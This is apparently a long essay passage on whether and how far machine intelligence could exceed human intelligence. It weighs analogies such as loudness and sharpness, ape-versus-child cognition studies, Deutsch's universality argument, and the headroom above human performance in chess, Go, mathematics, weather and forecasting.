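An undistorted sound wave in air at normal pressure can reach at most 194 decibels, measured at the wave's peak, or 191 by the more usual average. An explosion can raise the pressure further, but it produces a shock wave instead of an undistorted sound. In air at ten times normal pressure, the limit would be 20 decibels higher. (A tenfold increase in pressure adds 20 decibels instead of 10 because intensity rises with the square of pressure.) The limit therefore depends on the kind of wave and the air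 it travels through, and a limit on what brains can do might likewise not apply to minds made of something else.

Sound begins to hurt at about 120 decibels, where its intensity is only one 25-millionth of the intensity at 194 decibels. Dividing 120 by 194 gives 62 per cent, but that percentage is misleading because zero decibels, unlike zero intensity, is not silence. Anyone who says that people are "60 per cent of the way" to the limit of intelligence would need a scale with a true zero.

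More loudness is useful only up to a point. A fire alarm has to wake everybody in the building, and making it any louder than that only hurts their ears. In a competition that point can keep rising, because someone shouting across a crowded room has to be louder than everybody else who is shouting. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that even a small advantage in intelligence over rivals can bring a large reward.

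### Sharpness

People call clever minds sharp, but nobody in the debate about superintelligence seems to have based an argument on the comparison with blades. The comparison is still worth working out, because a blade can become vastly sharper without becoming any more useful.

A sharp blade is one that cuts with little force. Goda, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Soft Matter*, studied this with the simplest possible blade, a round steel wire, whose sharpness depends only on its radius. They pushed five wires, with radii from 125 to 470 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), through a soft gel. The force rose in a straight line with the radius r:

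newtons of force per metre of gel thickness = 1.6 + 0.031 × r

They interpret the 1.6 newtons as the force needed to break the chemical bonds along the cut, which even an infinitely thin wire would have to break. The rest mostly goes into damaging the gel next to the wire.

| Radius of wire (micrometres) | Force (newtons per metre of thickness) |
|---|---|
| 470 | 16.2 |
| 125 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
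| 1 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 |

The last three rows extend the line beyond the wires the researchers tested. Their computer model supports this extension, since it predicts that radii far below about 92 micrometres make almost no difference. *Cutting Mechanics of Soft Compressible Solids* (2024) found the same two regimes in a model of materials that shrink under pressure.

Sharpness has a limit because an edge cannot be narrower than one atom. The sharpest diamond tips in ordinary hardness testers have a radius of 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, more than a thousand times that of a carbon atom. A blade with an edge of that radius could become about a thousand times sharper, but it would then cut this gel only 0.2 per cent more easily, and it would be fragile. Even a razor's edge would soon chip on firewood, which is why axes have thicker edges.

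Sharpness is thus the opposite of the smoothness of Zeiss's mirrors, where the last small improvement matters most. If intelligence were like sharpness, minds could become far more intelligent than people and still do many jobs no better. How much extra intelligence helped would depend on the job, just as how sharp a blade needs to be depends on what it has to cut.

### Moves ahead and the bus timetable

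An engineer who judged wires only by their radius would keep reporting progress long after thinner wires had stopped cutting more easily. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao accuses believers in superintelligence of a similar mistake. Rao says they start with a vague trait, such as intelligence, and pick out one feature of it that they can count. For example, people think perhaps two moves ahead in a game, which is part of their intelligence. A machine might think 30 moves ahead, so believers conclude that it has more of the whole trait and call the result superintelligence.

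Rao replies that a printed bus timetable "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, but nobody considers it superintelligent. He adds that counting moves makes sense in Go because the board contains everything that matters, but that outside the game a plan can fail because the planner is wrong about the world.

The count leaves out the ability to adapt. If a bridge closes, the timetable still lists buses that will never arrive, whereas a good dispatcher finds another route. Rao is right that looking further ahead is not the same as being more intelligent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against inferring broad ability from excellence at one kind of task. But neither a timetable nor a Go program would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the warning applies only to people who predict superintelligence by extending a single trend.

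Rao also objects that words like "intelligence" make sense only for a being that has experiences, and that today's language models have none because their training data is not a coherent experience of a world. Bostrom's definition does not require experience. If a machine without experiences could plan and invent better than every human organisation, it would have the same advantage over them whether or not Rao called it intelligent.

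A commenter on the essay expects people eventually to build machines that run essentially the same algorithms as John von Neumann's brain, but a hundred times faster, and to make billions of copies with different skills. This route to superintelligence starts with a complete mind that has already existed instead of extending a single feature, so nobody has to guess what a higher value of "intelligence" would mean. But it assumes that engineers can reproduce what such a brain does.

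### Seven attributes compared

The table puts four questions to each of the attributes.

| Attribute | Is there a unit? | Is there a ceiling? | How near are known examples? | Does more keep being useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Metres per second | The speed of light | The fastest spacecraft reaches less than a 1,500th of it | Yes, until waiting takes up most of the time |
| Strength | Newtons | None in general, though each material and design has one | Engineers can usually add more cables and motors | Yes, while there are heavier loads to lift |
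| Height | Metres | None by definition, though weight and materials limit any tower | The tallest building is about 830 metres high | Up to a point, because lifts take up more and more of the floors |
| Roundness | None needed, since it is a ratio | 1, by definition | A football made of flat panels scores 0.97 | Depends on the use |
| Hardness | Pascals in dent tests, but tests disagree | Yes, set by chemical bonds | Diamond is almost there | Little, once a tool is harder than its material |
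| Loudness | Decibels for sound level, sones for perceived loudness | About 194 decibels for undistorted sound in air | Painful sound has a 25-millionth of that intensity | Only until everyone can hear it, unless others compete |
| Sharpness | No agreed unit, though edge radius is in metres | The width of an atom | Fine diamond tips are about a thousand times too blunt | No, once the material itself sets the force |

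Togelius also suggests that intelligence might be like colour, which combines separate amounts of red, green and blue, each with a maximum. It might be like volume, where separate dimensions multiply, so doubling a box's length, width and height makes it eight times as big. Or it might be like funniness, where people roughly agree on which jokes are funnier but find it hard to imagine a joke ten times as funny as the funniest one they know. He thinks we probably can't tell which analogy is best until somebody defines intelligence better.

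A better definition would help, but the comparisons already lead to different predictions:

- Speed, strength or height would be a good comparison if one measure worked equally well for animals, people and machines, and if higher values kept making new achievements possible.
- Roundness would fit if somebody calculated the best possible performance on a wide range of problems and found people within a few per cent of it.
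- Hardness would fit if different tests ranked minds in nearly the same order but gave very different gaps between them. More circles like the one in Go would count against it.
- Loudness would fit if each equal gain in what a system can do required multiplying its resources by the same large factor.
- Sharpness would fit if better and better systems stopped improving the results of a job because of something outside them, such as missing data, while still improving on tests of ability.
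- Volume would fit if a system's weakest ability held back everything it did, since a box with no height has no volume.

Different comparisons may well suit different fields. Forecasting the weather a month ahead could be like cutting gel with a wire that is already thin enough, while proving theorems could be more like lifting heavier loads.

### What an analogy can establish

Analogies work best as counterexamples to general rules. Diamond is a counterexample to the claim that anything that comes in degrees can go far beyond its best natural examples, and the cheetah is one to the claim that nothing can. Togelius mentions a paper on the impossibility of "supersized machines", which parodies arguments against superintelligence by applying them to size. He objects that its jokes depend on intelligence being the same sort of thing as mass. His objection is only partly right, because the comparison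 with size still answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. People differ in height, width and weight, yet an aircraft carrier is plainly larger than any of them. But the comparison does not show that anyone can build a machine far smarter than humans.

Analogies are a poor guide to how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Diamond holds the natural record for hardness, and the cheetah holds it for running speed. People have made materials perhaps 40 per cent harder than diamond, and a spacecraft 6,400 times as fast as a cheetah. Human intelligence is also a natural record, but we can't infer from that alone whether it could be exceeded by a little, like diamond's hardness, or by a lot, like the cheetah's speed.

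A comparison is more convincing if the same cause operates in both cases. Diamond is hard because of how carbon atoms bond, and nobody can change that. A cheetah's speed depends on its muscles, its bones and the food it can catch, but engineers can build a car without any of these. Legg's argument about the limits of the brain resembles the cheetah example because it concerns limits that machines need not share, which makes it stronger than an analogy alone. But it doesn't show how intelligent a machine could be, just as knowing that a car needs no muscles doesn't tell us how fast it can go.

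Physicists worked out the 194 decibels in the table from the pressure of air, and the limit on hardness from the way atoms bond. They did not find any of the table's ceilings by comparing one attribute with another. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the picture of intelligence as a fluid that engineers can keep pumping out of the ground, but holds that there are levels AI has not yet reached. Nobody can say how high those levels go without a theory that predicts how well a mind can perform from how it works, and no such theory exists.

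## The analogy from animals and humans to humans and machines

Animals and humans both have minds, unlike cranes and diamonds, which have none and so can't show how intelligence behaves. The comparison with animals also has a historical basis, since one family of apes did become more intelligent than the others, and its descendants now decide whether the others survive. Many writers expect machines to surpass people in intelligence and gain the same power over them.

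Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, imagined a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. In a 2015 radio interview quoted in Mike Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Bostrom used gorillas for the comparison, because their fate depends on what people do. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), Noah Smith writes that his pet rabbit bit his finger. A tiger would have killed him, and he thinks people keep rabbits instead because they can control a weaker animal. But people also put tigers in zoos, even though tigers are much stronger than people, so his example suggests that intelligence matters more than strength.

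Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) draws a staircase with ants near the bottom, chimpanzees higher and people one step above chimpanzees. Urban writes that a chimpanzee can get to know a skyscraper but can never realise that somebody built it. A machine two steps above people, he argues, would be just as far beyond their understanding, even if it tried to explain itself. A machine a few steps higher would be as far above people as people are above ants.

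Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can do and understand things that no chimpanzee can, because people are more intelligent.
2. The change in the brain that made this difference was small.
3. Machines can differ from people by at least as much as people differ from chimpanzees.
4. A second difference of that size would have similar effects.
5. So superintelligent machines would have as much power over people as people have over chimpanzees, and people could not understand what the machines were doing.

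The conclusion has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Bostrom's gorillas concern power, while Urban's skyscraper concerns understanding.

If intelligence is only ordinal, "a difference of that size" has no meaning. One can still claim, as *If Anyone Builds It* does, that a second clear gap could open, but one must then explain what opens such a gap. Brock objects that the gorilla analogy gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying the abilities that produce it.

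### Language and culture

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* identifies two differences between chimpanzees and humans: language that can express abstract ideas, and technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls both zero-to-one differences. Chimpanzees have no physics, and people have a lot. A species can go from none to some only once, so he rejects the fourth step. For example, astronomers already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, and a better mind could make only small corrections to their predictions.

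He also thinks the first step overstates how much individual brains contribute. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, but nearly all science and technology comes from the last few thousand years, during which human brains have hardly changed. Early humans could presumably have learned algebra if somebody had taught them. On this account, people's advantage over chimpanzees is mostly knowledge that many brains built up together, and a machine with a better brain would not automatically have better knowledge.

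The planets are a convenient example because astronomers have nearly finished the job of predicting their motion. Nobody can yet predict earthquakes or cure Alzheimer's disease. A mind that did either would take a zero-to-one step in that field, even though people began doing science long ago.

### Small children and apes

The best-known evidence for the importance of culture is a comparison of toddlers with apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from reading or school. They should have done better at everything if people are more intelligent in general, but mainly on social tasks if people are specialised for learning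 from one another.

All participants did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities and using tools. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The table gives the averages and some of the individual tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
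|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Finding a reward after the containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
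| Understanding hints about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that toddlers reason about the physical world roughly as well as chimpanzees do, but are already far better at learning from others. The researchers think this head start lets children absorb their culture's knowledge, which later makes them better at physical reasoning tasks too.

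The pattern is neat partly because of how the tasks were grouped. The stick task had only one trial but made up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children would have led the chimpanzees on physical tasks by about 73 to 67 per cent. The demonstration task made up a third of the social score, and without it the children's social lead would have fallen from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that people are better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children did better on physical tasks that depended on an unseen cause, such as working out from a noise which cup holds the reward.

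Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this study among nine that compared apes and children unfairly. The apes sat behind a barrier in an enclosure, whereas the children came to a laboratory with a parent. The children had also spent their whole lives among people who point at things. Leavens and colleagues cite as a refutation a study in which Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the same tests to apes that had grown up in close communication with people. Those apes scored much like the children.

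The age difference they complain about favored the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children two and a half, yet the children matched them on the physical tasks. By the age of ten, nearly all of the children would far outperform the chimpanzees. Schooling would explain part of that lead, but a chimpanzee would not benefit as much from school. Apes that people have taught to communicate have learned a few hundred symbols at most, and none has learned to read a book.

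### Whether machines can repeat the step

The main weakness in Vinding's objection is that culture made people powerful only because each person's brain could take it in. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, but this hasn't led to metalworking. Vinding himself writes that the human brain has a singular capacity to learn from others.

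Social learning and individual ability may evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean orangutans. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to become better learners in general, but two species are too few to rule out other causes.

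Machines can also use human culture without creating their own. Developers train language models on much of what people have written, so the models start with language and science. Models can then pass on what they learn by being copied exactly, which people cannot do. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, reading out a 500-gigabyte model would take more than 3,000 years, but a fast data link can copy it in under seven minutes. Every copy has all the skills of the original, whereas each new human engineer needs about twenty years of upbringing and education. If acquiring language was a zero-to-one step, exact copying might be another.

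Vinding draws a narrower conclusion, which this reply does not refute. If human power came from millions of brains working for thousands of years, human history gives no reason to expect one improved machine to overtake everyone by itself. That history is a better analogy for a large population of machines that learn from people and from one another.

Chimpanzees and other animals are also probably not at zero. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes the "ratchet effect", in which a culture keeps and builds on its earlier inventions. Some researchers add that the result must be too complex for any individual to invent alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* challenges the idea that only people pass this test. Trained bees showed others how to open a two-step puzzle box that no untrained bee had solved alone. Bighorn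 sheep that people moved to new ranges did not migrate at first, but over several generations they travelled farther and got better at reaching fresh grass.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures accumulate but argue that human culture differs because it never has to stop. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) explains the idea with Morgan's account of making his sons' breakfast. He has to fetch the equipment, add the ingredients in the right order, cook and serve, and each of these goals contains smaller ones. People seem able to nest goals indefinitely, but animals may be unable to plan with goals inside goals, which would limit what their cultures can produce.

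### Universality

If human thought is open-ended, perhaps no mind can be above human minds in the way that human minds are above those of chimpanzees. The physicist David Deutsch argues for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch thinks minds work like universal computers. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. A faster computer gets the answer sooner, but it can't compute anything that a slower one couldn't eventually compute. Similarly, some problems may need more memory or speed than a brain has, but people can supply those with paper and machines. Deutsch compares the belief in things beyond human understanding to a belief in the supernatural.

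Number systems show how a small change can produce universality. In a tally system, large numbers soon become unmanageable, and Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow. With ten digits and a rule that a digit's position determines its value, anyone can write any whole number. No other system could have a wider range, though some are shorter or easier to use. The second step of the chimpanzee argument could therefore be true and the fourth false. A small change in the brain could have had an enormous effect because it crossed a threshold, and there may be no second threshold.

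Vinding quotes two writers who reach a similar conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson says goldfish don't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can study minds in general, including minds more capable than their own. Naam imagines a computer built around a star and points out that physics limits how much it could compute and how quickly its parts could communicate. He adds that game theory describes how those parts might compete; a chimpanzee has no comparable knowledge of human politics.

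Understanding a mind in general is different from knowing what it will do. Somebody who has read how a chess program works can predict that it will beat them but not which moves it will make, because if they could predict its moves, they could play as well as it does.

The larger gap is between what a mind can grasp in principle and what it can grasp in a useful amount of time. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word it produces. A person could do the same arithmetic on paper, but at one operation per second without sleep, the first word would take more than 6,000 years. The person would then have followed every step without necessarily knowing why the steps led to that word.

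Understanding something slowly often helps little against a faster opponent. The Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spaniards and could have learned to make steel and gunpowder. But Hernán Cortés and his local allies, helped by a smallpox epidemic, took their capital in 1521, two years after he landed. Universality is therefore a much stronger objection to Urban's claim about understanding than to Bostrom's claim about power.

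Deutsch's own claim that human thought is universal is also hard to test. A system is universal only for some range of things. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, for example, but writing one half requires a further rule, and writing the square root of two requires another. People can't check whether human thought covers everything, because they couldn't name a thought that no person can have. Deutsch can answer that nobody has given a reason to believe such thoughts exist.

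It is also unclear who counts as universal. A newborn cannot explain anything and an adult can, but a child does not cross the line on any particular day. Most adults would probably never invent quantum mechanics, however long they lived. If understanding improves gradually from infancy to Einstein, it could keep improving beyond Einstein without crossing another threshold.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a reason to expect that machines could be more intelligent than humans. He suggests that humans are more like the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation than the most intelligent one possible, and that they hold their position because they got there first. Similarly, the Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first to make a controlled, powered flight, and the first aeroplane that works is unlikely to be close to the best possible.

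The argument is good, but it doesn't show that people have exactly the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began less than 12,000 years ago, arising independently in several parts of the world as the climate became warmer and steadier. People may have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before the climate allowed it. It would still be a coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best possible mind. Brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, which could have kept human intelligence from increasing further even if better minds were possible.

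### The elephant and the mouse

Even a much better brain may not bring much more power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people as a person is to a mouse, and Davis asks, "but what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Bostrom stresses how much power people gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect.

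An elephant's brain weighs over four kilograms, more than 10,000 times as much as a mouse's and about three times as much as a person's. Elephants have long memories and complicated social lives, but they don't control mice. If anything, mice have done better than elephants, because mice can live on what people throw away.

One answer is that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times as many as a human has. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The cerebral cortex, which matters more for planning and reasoning, has about 5.6 billion neurons in an elephant and 16 billion in a person.

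Scores on Herrmann's tests also don't track brain size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes, whose brains are two to six times as heavy. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh about a twenty-fifth as much as a chimpanzee's. Either brain size matters less than people assume, or the tests are too crude to detect what larger brains add.

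Bensinger, in his reply for MIRI, also says Bostrom cares about intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. Intelligence in that sense brings power by definition, but then someone has to show that better hardware will produce it, which Davis doubts. Bensinger also argues that the possible advantages of machines, such as thinking a million times faster, are much larger than any difference between elephants and mice. Evolution would have had trouble producing these advantages, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about what they would do.

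Extra neurons, like extra speed, do little for a mind that lacks the right abilities. Elephants have no language for recording ideas, so a bigger brain could not enable them to do science. Davis's elephant example is a good reason not to expect power from size alone, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if engineers enlarged a mind that could already do science.

### How wide the human range is

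Yudkowsky's drawing suggests that AI will get from the level of the least able people to that of the most able quickly, because it puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. His reason for placing them so close is that their brains are nearly identical. The chimpanzee argument doesn't imply anything about how long this step will take.

Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, answers that a less able person may have a very good brain with some faults in it. She compares this to a yard of rocket cars that all look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing a tank might take an afternoon, because the broken cars already contain nearly all of the design work. An inventor whose own car barely moves because it lacks that design work may need two centuries to match the fast ones.

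Harmful mutations could cause the faults. New ones arise in every generation while natural selection removes old ones, so people would differ in ability even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI became more capable than dead people years ago, but that didn't indicate it would soon match living people.

This defeats the argument from similar brains but doesn't show that the human range is wide. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that it is, using records that Grace collected at AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo. The table adds two more recent cases.

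| Task | Lower point | Upper point | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginners, 1950s | World champion, 1997 | More than 40 |
| Go | A child who gave the program an 11-stone start, 1997 | Lee Sedol, a many-time world champion, 2016 | 19 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | A person with little practice, late 2013 | A person with a lot of practice, early 2015 | Just over 1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | A doctoral student who did not much like mathematics, 2022 | A winner of three Olympiad gold medals, 2024 | About 2 |

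The two recent ranges are narrower, since neither starts with a beginner, and each depends on tests of very few people. But language models scored only about 7 per cent on the MATH problems when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published them in 2021, and still reached the medallist's 90 per cent in less than four years, so the slow crossing that Grace found in chess is not a general rule.

How quickly machines cross the human range doesn't settle how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are on Yudkowsky's line, because the line also includes mice. A mouse can't play chess, so a chess scale practically begins with human beginners. Vinding gives a beginner a rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the beginner about one point in every 2.9 million games against Carlsen. That is a very wide range of chess skill, but chess ratings don't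 measure how it compares with the difference between a person and a mouse.

Alexander tries several explanations for why the range looks so wide, one of which is that brains did not evolve for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which is painfully slow however fast the computer is. Bad chess players may be using their brains similarly, while good ones have found a way to use more of their brain's power. He sees self-driving cars as a problem for this explanation, because they also spent years between the worst and the best human drivers, although brains are well suited to seeing and moving.

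Another explanation is that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so perform in the human range on average. A self-driving car reacts faster than any driver but may be confused by ice or an animal running into the road. Alexander accepts that this happens, but finds it odd that the average lands within the human range so often.

He then considers whether Yudkowsky's drawing might be wrong. Suppose that on a scale of intelligence for all animals, mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and keeps gaining points at the same rate, it passes the village idiot after twelve and a half years, the average person after 25 and Einstein after 50, so most of its progress takes place within the human range.

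He invented these scores, and we can't tell from real measurements which drawing is right. Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to person is two and a half times as large as the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract, but smaller if we divide, since 7.5 is three times 2.5 and 2.5 is five times 0.5.

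In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. This difference of 450 is not much less than the 550 between the smallest of these brains and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain volume predicts only a small part of the differences in people's test scores, so this is weak evidence that human intelligence varies widely.

If the range really is that wide, machines would need longer to cross it. But it would also mean that evolution took apes from well below the village idiot to Einstein in a few million years, which is quick for evolution. Alexander infers that intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He notes that AI had not behaved like this when he wrote in 2017, because each better chess program still took a lot of work.

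Years are also a poor measure of the width of the range, because the resources behind AI don't grow at a constant rate. Vinding says that the computers running chess programs became about a million times more powerful as the programs went from novice to champion. Over forty years, that is growth of about 41 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about nine years, so AI could now cross an equally wide range in less than a decade.

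## How much room there is above human performance

Nobody can say how far a mind could surpass people overall, but in particular domains we can sometimes estimate the headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. A domain can have little headroom because it is easy or because it is unpredictable. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of intelligence would help anyone pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery.

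When a program beats the best people, the room above human performance must be at least as large as its lead. If its scores then stop rising, it may have reached the best performance the task allows, the test may be unable to measure further gains, or the developers may not know how to improve it. Only the first of these would also limit a superintelligence's performance.

### Chess and Go

Strong chess players expected for decades to stay ahead of computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, recounts that the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985 but lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued until at least 2017 that such a team could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the essay, the human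 partner had become useless by about 2013.

Ratings don't show how wide the gap now is between the best chess programs, which players call engines, and the best humans. The best engines are rated about 3,600 and Carlsen's record is 2,882, but these ratings come from separate pools of players, and only differences within a pool are meaningful. To link the pools, top engines and top players would have to play each other many times, and they hardly ever do, because nobody doubts who would win.

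Handicap games compare engines and humans more directly. In 2020 the engine Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1. Ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, which works poorly when the engine starts behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Developers have since trained a version of the engine Leela for handicap games, and it has beaten grandmasters at fast time limits despite starting a knight down.

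The best chess engines may have little left to gain, at least from the normal starting position. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 100 games against the engine Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 and drew 72. That score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. If a later engine drew 98 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other two, the perfect player would score 51 per cent and be rated just 7 points higher. In recent world championships of correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, nearly every game has ended in a draw.

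This flattening comes mostly from the task, since good play by both sides seems to lead to a draw, but partly from the test. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from positions that favour one side, which makes differences between engines visible again.

Go games rarely end in a draw, so draws do not hide improvements. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and 89 to 11 against a later version. The second result corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone start and still beat him, so it was possible to play at least two stones better than the best human. The trick that let amateurs beat KataGo shows that even very strong programs can be far from perfect.

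### Mathematics

In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best AI model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

In 2025, Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours to solve 23 of the easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 per cent, and the eight teams together solved 35 per cent. People do much better with more time, and people wrote the problems.

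Scores on Tier 4 cannot rise any further, but this is a limit of the test. Errors in a test can also create a ceiling, because even a perfect mathematician loses marks when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

Unsolved problems don't have this limit, because nobody needs to know the answer in advance to check a proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had not known about. But by January 2026 Terence Tao had reported that AI tools had solved one of the problems more or less on their own. He cautioned that experts had paid little attention to many of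 the problems AI was solving.

Later in 2026, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a field that experts had certainly been paying attention to. There is no sign here that performance flattens at the human level. But the number of solved problems doesn't show how much room remains, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty and nobody knows which open ones are within reach.

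### Weather

The task itself largely limits how good weather forecasts can be. Since about 1980, forecasters have gained roughly one day of range every ten years, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was a decade ago. They needed satellites and vastly more powerful computers to gain each day.

Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics were useful for about ten days in 2019, when the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend that by up to five days. Further tenfold improvements would probably add less, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a thunderstorm can double within hours, while a mistake about a large storm system takes a day or more. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, argued that for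 this reason the range of useful forecasts might stay finite no matter how small the initial error was.

AI programs already beat the best conventional forecasts, but not by much. FuXi, which researchers at Fudan University published in 2023, extended the useful range for large-scale pressure patterns from 9.25 to 10.5 days. Some evidence suggests that forecasts could improve further. When Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted an AI weather model's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had happened, the model kept some skill for more than 30 days. Real forecasters can't make this adjustment, because it requires knowing the later weather. Critics also suspect that AI models underestimate how fast small errors grow.

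How predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork and intuition before modern meteorology. Forecasters then could easily have concluded that they were near the limit of how well weather can be predicted.

### Political and economic events

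In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not be meaningfully better at forecasting elections than trained people, especially those who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect people to be close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that comes from the randomness of events, in both forecasting and persuasion.

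Researchers usually score forecasts by taking the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event has a real chance q and the forecaster gives it a probability p, then

expected Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q × (1 − q) is irreducible error, so a better forecaster can reduce only (p − q)². For an event with an 80 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.20. A perfect forecaster would say 80 per cent and expect 0.16.

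The best human forecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock named superforecasters, have a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A perfect forecaster would get about the same score if every question had a 91 per cent chance of going one way, but would score zero if the outcomes depended entirely on facts that somebody could have found out beforehand. The superforecasters' score fits both possibilities, so it does not show how much better a forecaster could do.

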